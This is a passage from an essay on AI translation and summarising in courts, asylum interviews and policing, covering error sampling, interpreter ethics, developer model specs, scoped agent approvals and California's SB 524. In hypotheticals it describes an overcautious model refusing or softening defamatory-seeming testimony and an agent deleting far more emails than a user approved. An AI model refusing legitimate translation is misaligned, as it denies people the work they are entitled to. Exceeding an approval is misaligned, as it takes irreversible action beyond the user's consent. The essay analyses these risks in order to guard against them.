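Doctors use a stronger version called teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in their own words. Ki and colleagues mention that physicians already use it across languages. For testimony, the official can restate what the applicant said. If the official asks, "So you arrived between the middle of August and the middle of September?", the applicant can correct the dates if they are wrong.

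None of these checks measures how a rendition makes the speaker come across. For that, researchers can have separate groups of listeners rate the source and the rendition, as Hale did with interpreted witnesses. Because individual ratings vary, the groups must be large. If credibility ratings typically differ from their average by 2 points, reliably detecting a 1-point shift takes roughly 64 listeners for each version. That is too many for a single case but practical for testing a product that will handle thousands of cases. Developers can also test a product with paired documents that differ in one claim, to see whether the model treats unwelcome claims differently.

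### How many renditions to check

An organisation that can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. If a share p of all renditions is seriously wrong, the chance that n checks include at least one bad rendition is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the Home Office's pilot, specialists removed 9% of summaries. If 9% of summaries are bad, 30 random checks have a 94% chance (1 − 0.91³⁰) of including at least one bad summary. If only 1% are bad, the chance falls to 26%, and it takes 299 checks to reach 95%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore not very reassuring, because the true rate could still be more than 9%.

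The formula holds only if checkers recognise every error. If they notice only a third of them, roughly the share that the physicians caught in AI-drafted messages, a 9% error rate looks like 3%. Thirty checks would then have only a 60% chance of finding an error, and reaching 95% would take 99 checks instead of 32.

Errors may also be concentrated in one language. Suppose a court has 900 Spanish translations and 100 Armenian ones, and the Spanish are all sound but 30% of the Armenian are seriously wrong. A random sample of 30 would contain about three Armenian translations and have a 40% chance of including no errors. Checking 30 of the Armenian translations alone would almost certainly find several. The court therefore needs a separate sample for each language, checked by someone who can read that language.

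## What should an AI intermediary and the system around it do?

Checking samples can show that an intermediary makes mistakes, but someone still has to decide what it should have done instead. Human interpreters have written rules about this. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) adopted its current code of ethics in 2012, and American federal courts set standards for the interpreters they hire. Between them, these rules give interpreters four duties that matter here:

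- convey everything the speaker says, without adding, omitting or altering anything
- stay impartial, and never soften or strengthen a message to suit one side
- correct their own mistakes promptly
- ask when something is unclear

The federal standards also tell interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language, so slang should stay slang.

These duties can be hard to carry out. Yi and colleagues point out that Australian codes stress accuracy and impartiality but give interpreters little practical guidance on style and nuance. In Mandarin, for instance, adding the particle 吧 (ba) to "he hit him" can make the statement a guess or invite the listener to agree. English has no matching particle, so an interpreter trying to be accurate still has to judge whether the speaker meant "He hit him, I suppose" or "He hit him, right?"

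### Conduit or participant?

Interpreters and researchers disagree about how active an interpreter should be. On the conduit view, which American judges adopted in their rule on translated statements, interpreters pass on each message and add nothing of their own. The best argument for this view is that nobody else in the room can check the interpreter's work. A judge who knows no Tamil can't tell an applicant's answer from an interpreter's improved version of it. An interpreter who drops a remark as irrelevant makes a decision that belongs to the judge, without the judge knowing. A strict rule also protects interpreters, who can tell an angry witness that they have to repeat everything.

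In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), the linguist Cecilia Wadensjö used recordings of Swedish-Russian interpreters to argue against treating interpreters as conduits. Building on Goffman's division of the speaker into several roles, Wadensjö showed that interpreters also coordinate the conversation. They influence who speaks next, ask people to repeat themselves and sort out misunderstandings. On this view, interpreters can't avoid making choices, and those who believe they make none are less likely to notice a bad one. The interpreter who explained the Aboriginal witness's "Yes" had to step outside the conduit role to avoid misleading the court.

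The two views conflict less than they seem to. Wadensjö mainly described what interpreters do, while the codes set out what they should aim for, which includes asking questions and correcting mistakes. They disagree over help that the other people in the room can't see, and here the conduit side has the better argument. When the Scottish interpreters replaced "incident" with "trouble", neither the lawyer nor the deaf witness could object, because they didn't know about the change. If an interpreter instead says aloud, "The interpreter would like to explain something," the judge can choose to ignore the explanation.

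A good rule for software would be the same: intervene when necessary, but openly.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Several rules in these documents apply to translation and summarising, though neither is a code for translators.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that translates or reformats a text should change only what the user or developer asked it to, and avoid creating false impressions through selective framing. OpenAI generally allowed models to translate or summarise sensitive material that a user supplied, which would cover many of the criminal rulings that models refused in the Swiss tests.

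OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent". Mowshowitz compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. These documents describe a goal, and OpenAI admits that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

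Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) contains similar rules. It says that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If it does only part of a task, it should make that clear instead of quietly handing over a weaker version. It should never create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

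Those honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view. A translator who accurately renders a lie isn't lying, so a model can stay honest without correcting a witness. But with every rendition, the intermediary also implicitly claims that this is what the speaker said. If Claude turns "maybe twice" into "twice", that claim is false, even if the guard did hit the man twice. Askell and colleagues don't spell this out, though it follows fairly naturally from their rules.

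The larger gap concerns whom the model works for. Anthropic uses "principals" to mean the people and companies whose instructions Claude follows, not the people whose words it conveys. In its example of Claude as a translator, the person who wants the translation is a principal and the other person in the conversation is not. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that other person, but it doesn't represent their interests. OpenAI divides authority similarly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct applications and users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI sets.

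Under either scheme, an asylum applicant whose interview the Home Office summarises gives the model no instructions, and the applicant's words reach it as a document. Both companies want their models to consider the people their work affects, but that is weaker than an interpreter's duty of impartiality. Suppose officials told the model to list only the contradictions in an interview. A court interpreter would refuse to interpret only the damaging answers, but a model would have some reason to comply, since a lawyer preparing a cross-examination might legitimately want such a list. The list becomes misleading if someone later reads it as a summary of the interview, so the model should at least give it an accurate title.

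### An insult, a falsehood, an ambiguity and an admission

Four examples show how far these rules go.

When the Italian father said, "Tell him he's an idiot!", a professional interpreter would have passed on the insult. A model translating live should do the same, because both men know whose words they are, and OpenAI's rule against unrequested changes also supports this. The model should match the insult's force as well as its meaning, since a literal translation of a mild swear word can be far harsher than the original.

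If the father hasn't sent the message yet, the model can also tell him privately that the message will sound insulting and offer a milder version, which he can accept or reject. A company might reasonably want to shield its staff from abuse. In that case, the staff should see a note that the software removed an insult, not a courteous sentence the customer never wrote.

An intermediary should treat a false claim similarly. Suppose a tenant wrongly tells a landlord that the law lets tenants stop paying rent as soon as a boiler breaks. The translation should repeat the mistake. If the tenant is the model's user, the model can warn them separately before the message goes out. Askell and colleagues recommend something similar for code, where Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. In court, the model shouldn't even add a note, because testing the evidence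 is the lawyers' job.

Another of Anthropic's rules could interfere with translating testimony. Askell and colleagues list helping someone "make defamatory claims about real people" among the things Claude should avoid, and they don't distinguish making an accusation from translating one. If a witness says that a named guard beat a prisoner, that claim could be defamatory if false, and an overcautious model might refuse to translate it or tone it down. Anthropic presumably doesn't want that, but an explicit exception for testimony would be safer.

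How a model should handle an ambiguous phrase depends partly on whether the speaker is still there. When the person seeking a restraining order said "si me hace algo", a model could have asked who they meant. Askell and colleagues count unnecessary clarifying questions as a fault in simple tasks, but this question is worth asking because it matters who a restraining order is against. When nobody can ask, as with a recorded interview, the model can write "he, she or they" or note that the speaker didn't specify who.

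Asking a speaker to clarify isn't always right. A witness under cross-examination may be vague on purpose, and a clarifying question from the interpreter gives them a second chance to answer. If the same ambiguity is possible in the other language, the translation should keep it, and the intermediary needs to ask only when it can't translate the statement without choosing one meaning.

In the last example, the speaker says something that harms them. Asked at a court counter how they got there, they say in Spanish, "I drove, but I don't have a licence." An interpreter has to translate this and mustn't give legal advice. Leaving out the admission would deceive the clerk. It could also hurt the speaker, because if the admission came out later, they would seem to have hidden it.

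A model working only for the speaker could warn them before passing the sentence on. But at a counter, the clerk and the visitor often share one device, and their interests may conflict. Anthropic's example has only one person seeking a translation, so it doesn't settle what Claude owes the clerk and the visitor. The app can avoid this problem by saying at the start that it will translate everything, as many interpreters do. This treats both people equally and warns them before they say anything they might regret.

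### Keep the source within reach

Even a well-trained model will sometimes break these rules, so the organisation using it needs safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour. The most basic safeguard is to keep the original beside the translation or paraphrase. The clerk who said "reduce the fine" could correct "reduce a fever" because the app displayed the English transcript. Manoucheka Charles's lawyer had no recording of the Creole, and so had almost nothing to check.

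Recordings take little space, but they create a privacy risk. An asylum interview may contain the names of relatives still in danger, and an applicant who knows that the Home Office will keep the audio may say less. Keeping the source also doesn't help a reader who can't understand it or never opens it.

Quoting decisive words exactly is an easy way to preserve them. An ordinary text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the transcript, without relying on another model's judgment. In KM's case, quoting "I think it was May or June" instead of writing "arrested in May" would have added only four words. Not every sentence needs exact quotation, but admissions, denials, dates and expressions of doubt usually do.

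It is hard to tell which words will be decisive before anyone knows what the case will depend on. A genuine quotation can also mislead out of context, as one from Frederick Price's sermon did. If the speaker used an interpreter, the quoted English is the interpreter's, so the summary should say so and link to the audio.

A summary is faster to check when each sentence links to the passage it is based on, a feature the Home Office's pilot lacked. But software can link to the wrong passage, and a reader who sees a link may trust the sentence without checking the passage.

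Like entailment tests, links can't reveal an omission. Software could partly fix this by highlighting the parts of the transcript that no summary sentence links to. If the summary of a 50-page interview draws on only 12 pages, the official could skim the other 38 for anything important. Skimming would use up some of the time the summary saved, and the summary could still omit a fact from the 12 pages it draws on.

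Summaries should also label reported claims as reported. "The applicant said that soldiers arrested him" is only a few words longer than "Soldiers arrested the applicant". The verb should be neutral, since "claimed" suggests doubt and "admitted" suggests guilt. Repeating "the applicant said" in every sentence is dull to read, so both people and models may leave it out. One label at the top of a page is easier to read but is lost when someone copies a paragraph into another document. *Time* magazine's story about Frank Pape, which left out the word "alleged", shows how easily a label can be lost.

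### Make instructions and approvals checkable

The system should also keep users' standing instructions from being lost in summaries. Wang and colleagues kept constraints in a separate list, which raised compliance above 90% but required running a second small model. The system also has to remove or update old entries in such a list. For example, "Delete nothing until I confirm" should no longer block a deletion once the user has confirmed it.

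A list can remind an agent of a rule but can't enforce it. *Delegation as Data*, a 2026 article about OpenClaw, describes a stronger approach. When an agent creates a subagent, it gives the subagent only some of its own powers, and separate software enforces the limits whatever the prompt says. With this approach, Summer Yue's agent could have been allowed to read and sort emails but not to delete them until Yue pressed a button outside the conversation. If a summary had then left out Yue's instruction, any attempt to delete emails without that approval would have failed with an error message.

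These limits make the agent less convenient because it has to stop and wait more often. Someone also has to write them in terms that software can test, which is easy for "don't delete emails" and very hard for "don't make me sound desperate".

Approvals become risky when one agent passes them to another. If a subagent reports to its orchestrator that the user has approved some deletions, the orchestrator should treat this as a report that may be wrong, because Anthropic tells Claude to treat a subagent's output as information and not as an instruction from a principal. But when the orchestrator sends the same message to a subagent, it acts as that subagent's operator or user, so the subagent has a reason to trust it, even though the orchestrator may be just as mistaken about what the user said.

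The LessWrong post *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says that the constitution doesn't really consider communication between agents. The post overlooks the constitution's passage on orchestrators, though that passage mostly covers who counts as a principal, not how to verify what a principal reports. Anthropic wrote that it would probably give more detailed guidance on multi-agent settings.

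Another of Anthropic's rules does help. When a message may not come from the person it names, Claude should be warier if the message loosens a restriction than if it asks for more caution. So an agent told second-hand that the user wants it to stop can just stop. If the message is wrong, the user loses some time, but if the agent acts on a mistaken "go ahead", the user could lose their emails.

An approval can also become broader as it is passed along. If a user agrees to delete 40 newsletters but a subagent is told only that the user "approved the deletions", it may delete 400. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that authority may expand as it spreads through a system unless its scope is clear. Instead of a sentence, the software could send a record that lists the 40 emails, who approved deleting them and when the approval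 expires. The agent's program could then check each deletion against that list. This wouldn't help a user who approved the list without reading it.

### Tell people and let them correct the record

People can't object to an AI paraphrase or translation if they don't know about it. Spulak recommends that courts tell people when they use machine translation and explain its limits, obtain informed consent before using it in person, and provide a way to complain. A notice costs very little, but a person has to translate it, or someone may consent to machine translation on the basis of a bad machine translation. Consent also means little if the only alternative is to come back in three weeks.

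Adding a disclaimer to a paraphrase or translation doesn't make it any better. US Justice Department guidance that Spulak cites strongly discourages unreviewed machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added". Readers learn from a disclaimer that something might be wrong, but not what, so they may distrust good and bad translations equally, or ignore the warning because it appears on everything.

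Letting speakers correct the record is more useful, because they know what they meant. Reading a 400-word summary aloud to them takes about three minutes, or six with an interpreter repeating it in another language. With another ten minutes for corrections, the check would take about 16 minutes, less than the 23 minutes that officials in the Home Office's pilot saved on each transcript, although arranging a call and an interpreter would add time and expense.

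Some speakers will still miss errors or be too tired to object. Others may use the opportunity to change their story. It is safest to keep both versions along with the recording, which can show whether a speaker is correcting the summary or their own earlier answer.

Organisations also need to correct mistakes they discover later. An interpreter who notices an error can tell the court at once, but a model doesn't return to a summary it has finished. If the Home Office found in June that its tool had been dropping "I think" since April, officials would have to correct the summaries themselves. They would need a log showing which summaries the tool had written, who had used them and which claims had been decided with them.

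### Police reports and California's SB 524

A California law already requires police to use some of these safeguards. Since 2024, American police departments have been able to buy software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, transcribes the audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in gaps, edits the draft and signs it. Prosecutors may rely on the report to decide whether to bring charges, and defence lawyers may use it to cross-examine the officer.

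A police report is supposed to be the officer's own account, but the model drafts it from audio. The audio doesn't show that a suspect reached for a pocket, and the model may treat a sarcastic "Sure, I did it" as a confession. In Heber City, Utah, a department testing such software received a draft saying an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. An officer would notice that error before signing, but could easily miss a missing "maybe".

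Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also worry that an officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything may start to remember the event as the draft describes it. Asking officers to record their own recollection first would reduce this risk, but also remove much of the time saving that makes the software attractive. Even that time saving is uncertain, because in a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) found that officers using AI didn't finish their reports any faster.

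The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. If a signed report contained an error, nobody could tell whether the model or the officer had introduced it. The officer could blame the software, and the defence couldn't check.

California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, addresses this directly. Since 1 January 2026, police agencies in the state have had to follow these rules for reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI:

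- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI helped to write it.
- The officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio it worked from.

The law also restricts what vendors can do with the information police give them. Under the law, an AI draft is not the officer's statement, and only the official report can be. This is sensible because the officer didn't write the draft, and it avoids the Home Office's mistake of calling a psychiatrist's report KM's "account". But it may make it harder for the defence to challenge the officer using differences between the draft and the final report.

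Keeping the first draft is the most valuable of these duties, and storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing. A department or a court can compare the draft with the recording to see what the model changed, and with the signed report to see what the officer changed. They can also find out whether officers sign nearly every draft unchanged.

The comparison helps only if someone makes it, and most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, often before a defence lawyer has had time to go through hours of video. The signature is also a weak safeguard, because people who review AI drafts can overlook mistakes, as the physicians did when they missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. The disclosure covers the whole report and doesn't mark which sentences came from the model.

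SB 524 also gives witnesses no right to see how the software reported what they told the officer. A neighbour who said "I think it was him" may not learn that the software wrote "it was him" until a lawyer reads the report out in court.
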